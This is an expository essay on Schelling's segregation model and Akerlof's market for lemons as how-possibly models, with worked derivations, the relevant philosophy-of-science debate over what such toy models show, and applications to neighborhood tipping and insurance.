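# Schelling's Segregation Model and Akerlof's Market for Lemons as How-Possibly Models

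## What a how-possibly explanation claims

Economists, sociologists and philosophers of science use two theoretical models, Schelling's segregation model and Akerlof's market for lemons, as standard examples when they ask how people can learn about the real world from a very simple invented one. Thomas Schelling, an American economist, published his model in 1971 and again in a 1978 book. Its best-known subject is the separation of racial groups in cities. George Akerlof, also an American economist, published his model in 1970. It describes trade between sellers who know the quality of what they are selling and buyers who do not.

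Schelling put two kinds of coin on a grid, left some squares empty, and moved any coin with too few neighbors of its own kind to the nearest empty square where it had enough. Even when the rule requires only a third of a coin's neighbors to be of its own kind, the coins strongly tend to form separate blocks.

Akerlof imagined a used-car market in which each owner knows how good his car is, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars sold. In his main version, no car sells at any price, even though every car is worth 50% more to buyers than to its owner.

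Neither model contains measurements from an actual city or market. The debate about them is over what they give anyone reason to believe without such data.

### Models, targets and toys

*Is credibility a guide to possibility* (Sjölin Wirling 2021) describes a typical scientific model as an artificial system that scientists use to learn about the world. It has a concrete or mathematical structure and an intended interpretation. For example, an engineer can test a small copy of an aircraft in a wind tunnel to learn how the aircraft will behave. The copy is the model, and the aircraft is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* calls the "target system", the selected part of the world that the model represents.

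The wind tunnel has a clear target, but Schelling and Akerlof were much less definite about theirs. Schelling said his coins could stand for blacks and whites, but also for men and women, officers and enlisted men, or surfers and swimmers. Akerlof wrote that he chose the car market because it was concrete and easy to understand, and that it was neither especially important nor realistic. He also had insurance, hiring and credit in mind.

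Schelling's and Akerlof's models are both toy models. Sjölin Wirling, who lists the two among her stock examples, applies the term to models that are very abstract, very simple and highly idealized, meaning that they contain many assumptions their makers know to be false. Toy models leave out factors that everyone agrees are at work in the target, and no known method removes their false assumptions one by one. An engineer who has ignored air resistance can add it back and get a more accurate result, but no similar series of small corrections turns Schelling's sheet of sixty-four squares into a model of Chicago.

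Some toy models get their credibility from a well-tested theory. A model of one planet going round the sun, with the other planets left out, is based on Newtonian mechanics, which physicists have tested thoroughly. In *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) call such models embedded, and they call toy models without such a theory autonomous. On their view, an embedded toy model can, under certain conditions, give understanding of how things actually work, whereas important autonomous ones are sometimes best interpreted as giving understanding of how things possibly work. Sjölin Wirling counts the checkerboard and the lemons market as autonomous. There is no well-confirmed theory of segregation from which Schelling could have taken his rules.

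### The catch at twenty feet

The contrast between "possibly" and "actually" comes from the philosophy of history. By the 1950s, Carl Hempel had made prominent the theory that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and a statement of prior conditions. William Dray (1957), in *Explaining Why and Explaining How*, argued that this theory leaves out a kind of explanation, which he illustrated with an example from a magazine column.

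A radio announcer in Victoria, British Columbia, said that a long fly ball was going to hit high up on the center-field fence, and then that the center fielder had caught it. Listeners who knew that the fence was twenty feet high could not work out how. The spectators had seen the fielder run up the ladder of the scorekeeper's high platform at the back of center field.

The listeners had good reason to think the catch impossible and good reason to trust the announcer, and the ladder removed the conflict. They did not need to hear about the fielder's motives, and learning that professional fielders usually catch long fly balls would not have helped them. In Dray's terms, a how-possibly explanation overturns the presumption that something could not have happened, while a why-necessarily explanation overturns the presumption that it need not have happened, by showing that in the circumstances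 it had to. He added that the difference has nothing to do with free will. For example, a skier who hears that an avalanche has destroyed his usual resort, where there is never enough snow for a decent day's skiing, is in the same position as the listeners, and an account of the freakish winter will satisfy him.

Dray expected the objection that the ladder is only part of an explanation, one necessary condition among many, and that a serious inquirer would go on to find the rest. He granted that someone who has heard about the ladder can still ask why the catch happened, while someone who knows why it had to happen no longer needs to ask how it could. But he argued that the ladder fully answers the listeners' question, and that demanding a full set of sufficient conditions changes the question. He therefore treated explaining how something could happen as a separate task. According to *Understanding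 With Models* (Verreault-Julien 2019), Hempel disagreed, holding that Dray's point was about audiences, who need different information depending on what they already believe, and that the logic of explanation stays the same. Hempel did allow for "potential" explanations, which have the right logical form but premises that may be false.

In Dray's baseball story, the ladder was really there and the fielder really climbed it. Dray insisted on this, but later writers who borrow his term tend to leave it out. Verreault-Julien notes that when Dray returned to the subject in 1968, he reserved a separate label, "possible explanation how-possibly", for an answer that has the right form but cites a false or irrelevant condition. In much of the recent literature on models, Dray's term has a meaning closer to Hempel's idea. In this looser and now common usage, a how-possibly explanation is an account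 of what could produce a phenomenon, without the claim that it did, while a how-actually explanation is an account of what did produce it.

Suppose a fielder climbs a ladder by the fence to catch a high ball. A listener at home who has never seen the field, and who guesses that there may have been a ladder by the fence, has a how-possibly explanation. A spectator who watched the fielder climb has the how-actually explanation. If the fielder had stood on a teammate's shoulders instead, the listener would have been wrong about that catch but still right about one way such a catch could be made.

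Verreault-Julien puts the difference into a compact form. Let *p* be the phenomenon and *q* the proposed cause:

- how-actually: *p* because *q*
- how-possibly: possibly (*p* because *q*)

On the usual realist view, the how-actually statement is true only if *p* and *q* are both true and *q* explains *p*. The how-possibly statement doesn't require *p* or *q* to be true, but each must be possible in the investigator's sense of "possible" (there are several senses, and the choice among them matters a good deal). An investigator can therefore have enough support for the possibility claim without any evidence that *q* produced *p* in an actual case, or even with evidence that something else did. If *q* did produce *p*, then it could have, but the converse doesn't hold.

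Verreault-Julien shows that this form suits the checkerboard better than either of the older ones. Dray's listeners doubted that the catch could have happened, but nobody doubted that American cities could be segregated. People doubted that anything short of strong discriminatory preferences could cause segregation, so the cause is the surprising part of Schelling's result. Dray's scheme would also require a mild preference to be necessary for segregation, but segregation can have other causes. Hempel's standard for a potential explanation is too weak. A story in which the camel got its hump by grumbling can have the form of an explanation, and most readers take Schelling to have offered more than that.

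### Two readings of the same two papers

In *Credible Worlds*, Sugden (2000), an economist at the University of East Anglia, treated the two models together as a philosophical problem. He built models himself and was uneasy about the practice. He wondered whether economic theory had become like chess, which was once a model of warfare and is now only a game. He chose the checkerboard and the lemons market because he thought them "theory at its best". This was a sensible test, because if nobody can learn anything about the world from these two models, ordinary ones are unlikely to do better.

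Neither author states a testable hypothesis. Sugden points out that Akerlof's only empirical remark about used cars concerns lunch-table talk about the large price difference between new cars and those that have just left the showroom. Akerlof gives no figures for the difference and no evidence that the owners of nearly new cars know much more about them than buyers do. His main result also does not fit the difference, because trade stops altogether in the model, while nearly new cars do sell in real life. As further support, he discusses insurance, hiring, dishonest dealing and credit in poor countries, which he says resemble the model. He also counts guarantees and brand names as support, although they stop other markets from resembling it. Sugden remarks that a follower of Karl Popper, who held that scientific claims must risk refutation, would see all the hallmarks of pseudo-science.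 Schelling's evidence is just as informal. He describes the cafeteria of a baseball training camp, where a player may be at ease at a mixed table but not want to be the seventh man at a table with six players of the other color.

Sugden nevertheless takes both men to be talking about the real world. Each has noticed a regularity, R. For Schelling it is racial segregation that persists while the boundaries between neighborhoods shift, and for Akerlof it is the tendency of bad products to drive out good ones. Each also proposes a cause, F, which is a common wish not to be heavily outnumbered in Schelling's case and the seller's better information in Akerlof's. On Sugden's reading each author then implicitly makes three claims:

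- R occurs, or often occurs.
- F operates, or often operates.
- F causes R, or tends to cause it.

On this strong reading, the casual evidence about cafeterias and insurance bears on the first two claims, and Schelling and Akerlof rely on their models to support the causal claim. This support is odd because each author wrote F into the rules of his invented world, and R then appeared there in an extreme form. It is unclear why that should make anyone more confident that F causes R in Philadelphia. Sugden's answer appeals to how credible the invented world is as a place that could exist.

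Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, suggested a more modest reading of the two papers to Sugden. Hausman had written in 1992 that much economic theory is "conceptual exploration", the study of what follows within a model, with no claim about how the model relates to the world. On this reading, Schelling found a counterexample. Many people thought that segregation must come from either deliberate policy or strongly segregationist preferences, and he described a case with neither. His three claims are then only that lasting segregation could arise, that mild preferences could be at work, and that those preferences could cause the segregation. Akerlof, on the same reading, showed that textbook results about efficient trade depend heavily on an assumption about who knows what, and the used cars are only a story to help the reader. Sugden writes out the "could" version only for Schelling,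 but it is easy to do the same for Akerlof. Good cars could disappear from a market, sellers could know more than buyers, and this difference in knowledge could be why the good cars disappear.

The difference between the readings matters to anyone who wants to use the models. A city official who accepts the strong reading of Schelling has some reason to believe that mild preferences help keep her city divided. If she accepts only the weak reading, she has another possible cause to investigate but no reason yet to think it likely.

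Sugden concedes that both Akerlof and Schelling use wording that encourages the weak reading. Akerlof writes that the interaction of quality differences and uncertainty "may explain" important institutions of the labor market. Schelling says his exercise with coins can at least persuade people that "certain mechanisms could work", and that it may disprove a few notions that rest on reasoning no more complicated than his own. When Sugden presented his paper, he was surprised by how many economists leaned toward the weak reading.

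Sugden still doesn't accept the weak reading as the whole story, mainly because Schelling and Akerlof both give so much space to real life. If Schelling had wanted only a counterexample, his baseball camp example would be redundant, and so would Akerlof's pages on insurance and guarantees. Sugden compares the two models to concept cars, since they are sketches of explanations that Schelling and Akerlof expect somebody to develop into working ones. He reads Akerlof's "may explain" as an expression of confidence that the approach will succeed.

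This is a persuasive account of what Schelling and Akerlof hoped for. It does less to show what they were entitled to conclude, since an author can hope for an explanation and establish only a possibility. The argument from redundancy is also weaker than it looks, because Sugden treats the "could" of the weak reading as bare logical possibility, for which a consistent set of rules is enough. If Schelling instead meant that mild preferences could divide a city of people more or less like actual Americans, he would need some evidence that such people can have such preferences, and the cafeteria is evidence of that kind. Verreault-Julien's formula allows this intermediate position, in which the claim is still about what could happen but facts about the world bear on it.

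The question remains open. Sugden returned to it in *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms* (2009), where he again presented conceptual exploration and credible worlds as rival accounts of how models help. According to Çevik (2025), the dominant view among philosophers who think economic models explain anything is now that they mostly explain how-possibly. That is closer to the weak reading than to the strong one. But agreement among philosophers cannot settle what these two models support. Other evidence includes what Schelling and Akerlof wrote, what follows mathematically from their assumptions, and what later researchers found in real neighborhoods and markets. Which reading does that evidence support, and what follows for other toy models?

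## Schelling's checkerboard and what it derives

Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, worked out the checkerboard by hand, moving counters around a sheet of paper and counting neighbors. The article uses stars and zeros on a grid of 13 rows and 16 columns. A chapter of his 1978 book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* uses pennies and dimes on a grid of eight by eight. Both versions follow nearly the same steps:

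1. Scatter the two groups over the grid at random, one resident to a square, and leave between a quarter and a third of the squares empty.
2. Count as a resident's neighbors everyone on the eight squares around him. (A square on the edge of the grid has only five squares around it, and a corner has three.)
3. Choose a threshold, which is the smallest share of like neighbors with which a resident stays put. If a resident has *n* neighbors and *s* of them belong to his own group, he is content when *s*/*n* is at least as large as the threshold. Empty squares do not count.
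4. Take the discontented residents one at a time. Move each to the nearest empty square where he would be content, measuring distance in squares, horizontally and vertically.
5. Repeat with anyone whom the earlier moves have made discontented, and stop when everybody is content.

Residents respond only to their current neighbors and never anticipate what others will do. Schelling warned that a run may not satisfy everybody, since a discontented resident may find no suitable square, but with this many empty squares there usually is one. Rogers and McKane (2011), in *A unified framework for Schelling's model of segregation*, say that he was not entirely explicit about who moves next or what "nearest" means. They are right about the order of moves, for which Schelling admitted he followed no exact rule, but he did define distance, as in step 4.

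### One move and what follows from it

Suppose the threshold is one-third and a dime's neighbors are two dimes and five pennies. Its share of like neighbors is 2/7, or about 29%, so it moves to the nearest suitable square. That square has three dimes and three pennies around it, which raises the dime's share to one-half.

The dime's departure changes the count for all seven of its old neighbors. One of the two dimes among them had two dimes among its six neighbors, exactly the third it needed. It now has one among five, or 20%, and has to move too. The pennies are better off. One had two pennies among its seven neighbors and would have left at its next turn, but it now has two among six and stays.

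The effects are reversed at the new square. A penny there was content with two pennies among its six neighbors. The arriving dime makes that two among seven, so the penny becomes discontented and has to move, while the dimes next to the new arrival become more secure. In this example, two coins were discontented before the move and two are after it. But the area around the old square now has a larger share of pennies and the area around the new one a larger share of dimes, and the next two moves will probably increase both shares further.

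Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues (2026), in *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience*, simulated the model on a much larger grid and traced the separation to chains of this kind. A random start leaves a few residents badly outnumbered. They move early and disrupt the neighborhoods they join. A neighborhood of only eight squares promotes these chains because more residents start out discontented and each arrival or departure makes a large difference to a small count.

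### How much segregation, and at what threshold

Schelling set the threshold at one-half for his first run and placed 138 residents at random. At the start, zeros had an average of 53% like neighbors and stars had 46%, and 43 residents were discontented. Once everyone was content, five-sixths of the average zero's neighbors were zeros and four-fifths of the average star's were stars. The number of residents with no neighbor of the other kind had risen from 13 to 54. Schelling had worked from the center of the board outward. When he started from the same position but worked down from the upper left corner, the division was even sharper, with two-thirds of the residents having no neighbor of the other kind. He concluded that the order of moves greatly affects the particular outcome but has little effect on its character.

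Nobody in these runs demanded anything like 80%. If stars and zeros alternate like the colors on a checkerboard, every resident away from the edges has four neighbors of each kind and is content at a threshold of one-half. Some mixed arrangements would therefore suit nearly everyone, but residents who start in random positions and move one at a time for their own benefit do not reach them.

The model is famous for the claim that a threshold of one-third is enough to produce segregation. Sugden, who follows the 1978 chapter, says his own computer program confirmed it. Schelling is more cautious in the 1971 article. With groups of equal size, he calls the segregation "slight" at a threshold of about one-third and "striking" at one-half. Residents who demanded that about a third of their neighbors be like them ended up with fewer than 1.5 like neighbors for each unlike one, or less than 60%.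 Those who demanded half or more ended up with upwards of four like neighbors for each unlike one, or upwards of 80%.

Rounding may account for part of the disagreement. A resident with seven neighbors cannot have exactly a third of them, so Schelling used whole numbers in his one-third run. He asked for one like neighbor out of four or fewer, and two out of five or more. A strict reading of "at least one-third" demands more in three of the eight cases:

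| Number of neighbors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like neighbors needed, strict one-third | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Like neighbors needed, Schelling's 1971 run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Under the 1971 version, the dime with two like neighbors among seven would not have moved. Boke and colleagues, whose program uses exact shares, find that Schelling's original rule begins to produce segregated outcomes at a threshold of about 0.3. No resident with eight or fewer neighbors can have a share between 2/7 and 1/3, so a threshold of 0.3 is equivalent to a strict one-third rule. Their result therefore fits the 1978 claim.

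The relative size of the groups also matters. When Schelling made one group half as large as the other and kept the threshold near one-third, the minority went from about one like neighbor for every two unlike ones to about two like neighbors for every unlike one. With equal groups, he found that segregation rises steeply as the threshold goes from about 35% to 50%. A higher threshold makes more residents discontented at the start. It also sends each mover to a place with more of his own kind, and the extra moves drive out more people who had been content.

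In Schelling's 1971 runs with equal groups, striking segregation came from residents who refused to be a local minority. That preference is much weaker than wanting a segregated city, but stronger than not wanting to be heavily outnumbered, which is how Sugden describes the cause. A reader told only that "mild" preferences are enough cannot tell whether the model's residents refuse to be in any local minority or only object to being heavily outnumbered.

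### The line and the bounded neighborhood

The 1971 article begins with a simpler case, a single row of 35 stars and 35 zeros in random order. Each resident considers the four neighbors on either side and wants at least half of those eight to be like himself. At first, 26 residents are discontented. Each in turn moves to the nearest point that meets his demand, squeezing in between two others, and the row closes the gap he left. After two rounds everyone is content, and the row consists of six solid blocks averaging about 12 members. On average, 81.5% of a resident's neighbors are now like himself. Blocks of five would have been enough to satisfy everyone, as would a row of strictly alternating stars and zeros.

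The same chain of moves occurs in the row as on the checkerboard, but nobody needs a vacant square, so a shortage of places to go can't explain the clustering. The row also makes it easy to see that blocks form because discontented residents move to spots where enough of their own kind already stand together by chance. As one group becomes smaller, such spots disappear faster than the group shrinks, and its members collect in fewer and larger blocks. Schelling estimated that a minority of 10% with a threshold of one-half would form blocks of more than 100, if the row were long enough for any blocks to form.

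Schelling's other model, the bounded neighborhood, has a single area with a boundary that everyone recognizes. Everyone responds to the ratio of the two groups in the whole area, but people differ in the ratio they will accept. Residents leave when the ratio passes their limit, the least tolerant first, and outsiders move in when the ratio is acceptable to them.

In the first example there are 100 whites and 50 blacks. The most tolerant white accepts two blacks for every white, the median white accepts equal numbers, the least tolerant accepts no blacks at all, and the limits of the others lie on a straight line between these points. If the *W* most tolerant whites are in the area, the least tolerant among them accepts a ratio of 2 − *W*/50. All of them will therefore stay as long as the number of blacks is no more than

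*W* × (2 − *W*/50).

The 50 blacks have the same spread of limits, so *B* of them will all stay as long as there are at most *B* × (2 − *B*/25) whites.

If the area starts with the 25 most tolerant members of each group, everyone inside is content, because the whites would accept as many as 37 blacks and the blacks would accept 25 whites. But some whites outside also find this mixture acceptable, and they move in. The second formula never gives a number above 25, so once 26 whites are present, at least one black resident will be discontented, however many there are. The least tolerant blacks leave, which leaves the rest more outnumbered and makes the area acceptable to still more whites. Eventually all the whites are in the area and all the blacks have left. A different start can lead to the opposite result, but these are the only two stable outcomes.

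The bounded model can also end in a stable mixture. If each group has 100 members and the median person will accept a ratio of 2.5 to 1, a mixture of 80 and 80 is stable. All-white and all-black areas remain stable too, because nobody from the other group wants to be the first to enter.

On the checkerboard, everyone has the same threshold, and discontent spreads from place to place because neighborhoods overlap. The bounded area is a single neighborhood, where discontent spreads from less tolerant to more tolerant people because each departure brings the ratio closer to the next person's limit.

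Schelling added a fixed number of houses to the bounded model to study what Morton Grodzins and others had called neighborhood tipping. A neighborhood tips when enough members of a new minority move in that the earlier residents start leaving. Grodzins had cited 20% black residents as a common estimate of the upper limit for whites in some eastern cities. In the cases Schelling drew, nothing abrupt had to happen at the typical resident's limit. The least tolerant residents leave before that point, and the outcome also depends on how many people are waiting to move in. The tipping point could therefore differ from the average white resident's limit, even if a survey measured that limit correctly.

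### James Sakoda's board

Most of the material in the 1971 article dates from 1969. *Models of Segregation* (Schelling 1969), a RAND Corporation memorandum, already contains both kinds of model, and Schelling published a short journal article based on it the same year. Hegselmann (2017), in *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda*, traces this history and describes the 1978 chapter as a shortened version of the 1971 article that omits the model set on a line.

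The social psychologist James Sakoda put social groups on a checkerboard before Schelling did. His paper "The Checkerboard Model of Social Interaction" appeared in 1971, one issue before Schelling's in the same journal, and his 1949 dissertation contained a precursor of the model. Members of Sakoda's two groups have positive, neutral or negative attitudes toward one another and try to reach the most attractive square they can, whereas Schelling's residents settle for the nearest one that meets the threshold. In Sakoda's model, everyone on the board affects how attractive a square is, though distant individuals count for less. Sakoda called one of his attitude patterns "segregation", and Hegselmann argues that Schelling's model is in a certain sense a special case of Sakoda's.

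Google Scholar finds two citations of Sakoda's article from its first ten years. Hegselmann attributes this neglect partly to differences in the computation and display that Sakoda's and Schelling's models require, and partly to the tendency to give eminent scientists more credit than unknown ones for comparable work.

Sakoda presented his board as a general way to portray interaction among members of groups, while Schelling wrote that his ultimate concern was segregation by color in the United States, whatever else his counters could stand for. Schelling recalled in 2006 that he'd had no idea his work had uses beyond neighborhoods. Boards this similar can serve either purpose, so we can't tell from the rules alone what Schelling was claiming about American cities.

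### What Schelling claimed for it

In the 1971 article, Schelling does make one unhedged causal claim about the real world, that some segregation "results from the interplay of individual choices that discriminate". The claim appears in his first paragraph, well before any model. He supports it with everyday observations, such as people who join a church because they are more comfortable among their own color, and does not infer it from the checkerboard. The claim is not specifically about mild preferences, because he calls behavior discriminatory whenever an awareness of color, sex, age or the like influences a decision, whether the motive is hatred or slight unease.

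He then sets aside two other processes. One is organized action to keep people out, whether legal or illegal, open or covert. The other is economic sorting, which separates rich from poor and therefore, since color is correlated with income, whites from blacks. He says he is not claiming either is weaker or less important than individual choice. He leaves open which of the three accounts for most of the separation, and allows that his own subject might rank third, because organized segregation involves civil rights and economic segregation involves social equity.

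He also doubts that anyone can separate them cleanly. Fear of sanctions can make people conform even if the sanctions are imaginary, and a house-hunter may treat skin color as a sign of poverty. Economic differences could start a separation that prejudice then completes, so removing the differences might not undo it. A model that contains only individual choice cannot be used to estimate how much of Chicago's segregation comes from each source, and Schelling never suggested that it could.

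Schelling explains what the exercise does achieve in a passage of the 1978 chapter that Sugden quotes. He says that simple demonstrations can sometimes discredit propositions that begin "It stands to reason that", though such propositions may still be true. For example, someone might say it stands to reason that the people of a sharply segregated city want it to be segregated. The checkerboard shows that this doesn't follow, because it becomes segregated without anyone wanting segregation. One would need other evidence to find out whether the people of that city do want it.

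In the 1971 article, Schelling makes the same point when he warns that one usually cannot infer individual motives from aggregate patterns. He illustrates it with a run in which residents want three neighbors of their own kind and do not mind the other group at all. The resulting board is about as segregated as one from his first run, where everyone demanded that half their neighbors be of their own kind, and he invites the reader to guess the rule from the picture. The warning applies equally to the cause he favors, so a segregated map is poor evidence of mild preferences as well as of strong prejudice.

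He was also modest about his numbers. He wrote that the line of stars and zeros is "too abstract and artificial to be a motion picture" of people choosing houses. He thought the measurements from the checkerboard were unlikely to have any counterpart in the living world, and that his samples were too small for serious generalization. But he thought that comparisons between runs, such as the effect of making a minority smaller, "may be capable of some extension to that world". Here he tentatively hypothesizes that real cities might respond to some changes in the same direction as the board does, which is a stronger claim than bare possibility.

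Despite this caution, Schelling also gives real-life cases, which Sugden takes as a sign that Schelling wanted more than a counterexample. Schelling writes that the unease of a badly outnumbered player in the baseball camp's cafeteria "can lead to complete and sustained separation". The 1971 article has other cases, including an ice cream parlor in Lexington, Massachusetts, that closed after teenagers took it over and the mothers and lady shoppers stopped coming.

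Sugden is right about the aim, since Schelling plainly believed that feelings of this sort are common and that they separate actual people. But the cases are less direct evidence for the checkerboard than they look. Everyone at a cafeteria table counts the same companions, so the table is an example of the bounded model, and Schelling lists restaurants among the things that model might represent. He also uses only "can" and "could" when he connects mild preferences with sharp segregation.

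Even where a neighborhood really had tipped, the bounded model might not be the explanation. Schelling discusses a well-defined area of about 700 houses where the sale of the third house to a black family convinced everyone that the neighborhood would become mixed. Within about three years, more than half of it was black. This looks like the process in the bounded model, but Schelling also points out that lenders and sales agents who refuse to deal with black buyers in all-white neighborhoods may drop their refusal once a few black families have moved in. Demand blocked everywhere else then concentrates on that one neighborhood, which could change from white to black very quickly because lenders and agents were refusing black buyers in all the others.

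## Akerlof's market for lemons and what it derives

Akerlof (1970) derived his result in *The Market for "Lemons"* with about a page of algebra, whereas Schelling needed a board and a long series of moves to get his. "Lemon" is American slang for a defective car.

### Why nothing sells

The model has two groups of traders. Group one owns all *N* cars, and group two owns none. Each car has a quality *x* between 0 and 2, with every value equally common. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* units of money to its owner and 1.5*x* to anyone in group two. If the owner and buyer both knew *x*, they could agree on any price between those two values.

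But only the owner knows *x*. Buyers know the average quality of the cars on offer and cannot tell one car from another, so all the cars have to sell at the same price, *p*. The result then follows in a few steps:

1. An owner sells only if *p* is at least as high as his own valuation. At a price of 2 or less, the cars on offer are those with qualities from 0 to *p*, and there are *pN*/2 of them.
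2. Since all qualities are equally common, the average quality on offer is halfway between 0 and *p*, which is *p*/2.
3. A car of average quality is worth 1.5 × *p*/2, or 0.75*p*, to group two.
4. Nobody pays *p* for something worth 0.75*p*, so group two buys nothing. Group one values the average car at only *p*/2 and buys nothing either.
5. At a price above 2, every owner wants to sell. The average quality is then 1, which is worth 1.5 to group two and is still less than the price.

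This covers every positive price, so no car sells.

Suppose the price starts at 1.5, which is what the average of all *N* cars is worth to group two. Owners of cars with quality above 1.5 keep them, and the average quality of the cars for sale falls to 0.75. Buyers will then pay only 1.125. At that price, more owners withdraw, the average drops to about 0.56, and buyers will pay about 0.84. Each round cuts the price by a quarter and removes the best of the remaining cars. Akerlof describes this sequence in words as "the bad driving out the not-so-bad" and so on up the scale until no market exists.

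Buyers can't solve the problem by offering more. Autor (2004) explains why in his MIT lecture notes, *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, which repeat the derivation with paintings instead of cars. A higher price brings better paintings onto the market, but each extra dollar raises the average value of the paintings on offer by only 50 cents to sellers and 75 cents to buyers.

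Economists call this process adverse selection. The better-informed traders decide whether to stay in the market, and the other side faces a worse than average pool. The term comes from insurance, and Akerlof quotes two textbooks that use it. It differs from moral hazard, in which people behave differently after signing a contract because the other party cannot observe them, as when an insured driver takes less care. Akerlof also compares his result with Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, but he calls the analogy incomplete because both the people who spend the coins and the people they pay can presumably tell good ones from bad.

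Akerlof shows that the owners' extra knowledge is what prevents trade by removing it and changing nothing else. Owners now know no more about their cars than buyers do, so everybody judges a car by the average quality of 1. Owners will sell at any price above 1, and group two will buy at any price below 1.5. Trade takes place between those limits, at a price that depends on how much money group two has relative to the number of cars. If group two can afford all the cars, the sales raise total utility by half a unit per car, even though buyers know no more than before. Akerlof adds that the result is much the same if people have different estimates for different cars, as long as both sides share them. Uncertainty about quality therefore does no harm in this model unless one side is less uncertain than the other.

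### Changing one number

In Akerlof's example, the worst car is worth nothing to anybody. The following calculation, which is the present author's own and not Akerlof's, changes only that number. Let quality run from *a* to 2, with all values in between equally common. At a price *p* between *a* and 2, the average quality on offer is (*a* + *p*)/2, which is worth 0.75 × (*a* + *p*) to buyers. If buyers have enough money and compete with one another, they bid the price up until it equals that value, which happens at

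*p* = 3*a*.

Once 3*a* reaches 2, every owner is willing to sell, and the price is the average value of all the cars to buyers. The last column of the table gives the gain from the sales that take place as a share of the gain if every car went to group two.

| Lowest quality *a* | Price | Average quality of cars sold | Share of cars sold | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no sales | no sales | 0% | 0% |
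| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 22% | 8% |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 86% | 79% |
| 1 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 100% | 100% |

With *a* = 0.4, a price of 1.2 is an equilibrium. Owners of cars with quality between 0.4 and 1.2 are willing to sell, and the average quality of those cars is 0.8, which is worth exactly 1.2 to buyers. Only the worse half of the cars sells. With *a* = 1, every car sells at 2.25, because even the best car is worth only 2 to its owner.

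In every row, the owner knows the exact quality of his car, while buyers know only the average quality of the cars for sale. This inequality is the same whether all the cars sell or none do, so complete collapse is one of several possible outcomes.

Raising *a* narrows the range of possible qualities, so buyers know a little more, but the same thing happens if the range keeps its width and moves upward. If quality runs from 1 to 3, the average car is worth 3 to buyers, which is just enough to persuade the owner of the best car to sell. The 50% difference in valuation matters too. If buyers valued cars at more than twice what owners did, every car would sell even with *a* = 0.

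Models with only two qualities behave in a similar way. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), a background paper for the economics prize that Akerlof shared with Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz, gives the condition under which good cars leave such a market. Let λ be the share of lemons. Owners of good cars withdraw if

value of a good car to its owner > λ × (value of a lemon to buyers) + (1 − λ) × (value of a good car to buyers).

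The right-hand side is the most that buyers will pay for a car picked at random. In Autor's example, a good car is worth $2,000 to buyers and $1,600 to its owner, while a lemon is worth $1,000 to buyers and $800 to its owner. If 40% of all cars are lemons, a random car is worth $1,600 to buyers, which is just enough to keep the good ones on the market. If half are lemons, a random car is worth only $1,500 to buyers, so owners of good cars won't sell. The lemons still sell, at a price between $800 and $1,000.

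This example is closer than the main one to what people usually mean by bad products driving out good ones. It also shows that a small change can alter the outcome, since raising the share of lemons from 40% to 50% hardly affects how much more owners know than buyers do.

Before his main example, Akerlof writes that it is "quite possible" for no goods to trade at any price, and the example proves that possibility. In *Writing the "The Market for 'Lemons'"* (2003), an essay on how he came to write the paper, he says he saw that he could give interesting examples in which unequal information shrank the used-car market, "possibly even to the point of collapse". The algebra supports the claim that a market can collapse when sellers are better informed than buyers. It doesn't show that this always happens, and the table contains a counterexample.

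### The price of a nearly new car

In lunchtime conversation, people attribute the low price of nearly new cars to the joy of owning a new one. Akerlof offers "a different explanation". Sugden objects that this explanation does not fit a model in which no used car sells, and he is right about the main version of the model. He takes Akerlof to mean that the model shows an extreme form of a tendency that, in real life, only lowers the quality and price of the used cars people sell.

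But as Sugden acknowledges in a note, Akerlof partly answers the objection with a sketch that comes before the main model. In the sketch, cars are either good or lemons, and both kinds can be new or used. A buyer of a new car knows the chance of getting a lemon but not whether he has got one. After driving the car for a while, he has a much better idea. If used cars sold for as much as new ones, anyone who discovered he owned a lemon would sell it and buy another new car, with a better chance of getting a good one. Used cars must therefore be cheaper, and the owner of a good car is "locked in", because he can't sell it for even the price of an average new car.

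Akerlof gives no numbers in his sketch, but Autor does in an example. If half of all cars are lemons, a new car sells for $1,500 and a used one for at most $1,000. A car therefore loses at least a third of its price after the first sale, even though cars in this example never wear out. If only 40% are lemons, new and used cars can both sell for $1,600. So Akerlof's cause can produce the price drop he wanted to explain, but whether it does depends on facts about actual cars that he never gives.

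Sugden notes that Akerlof also never explicitly rejects the rival explanation, that the joy of ownership accounts for the price drop. Nor does Akerlof argue that guarantees and similar arrangements are missing from the used-car trade, and if they are common there, his own explanation is doubtful. Other economists later tested for adverse selection in used trucks, cars and insurance, with mixed results.

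The 2003 essay shows that Akerlof's interest in cars was serious. He wanted to understand why new-car sales rose and fell so much, because these swings were a major factor in the business cycle of the time. That led him to ask why people bought new cars instead of used ones, and he thought a major reason was that they suspected the motives of anyone selling a used car. Like Schelling, he believed more about the world than he could derive. He wanted to show that this suspicion pushed buyers into the new-car market and made business cycles worse, but he lacked the modeling ability to do it. He settled for a paper that used the car market as its example, proved that this market could collapse, and then discussed credit and insurance.

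### Insurance, hiring, dishonesty and credit

Akerlof's insurance example is the closest match to the used cars, except that the price rises instead of falling. He asks why people over 65 had such difficulty buying medical insurance when insurers could raise the premium to cover the risk. His answer is that applicants know more about their health than the insurer does. As the premium rises, the healthier ones decide the policy isn't worth the money, and the average applicant becomes sicker. There may be no premium at which the insurer can break even, although every applicant would pay the expected cost of his own care. Akerlof presents this as an argument for Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people.

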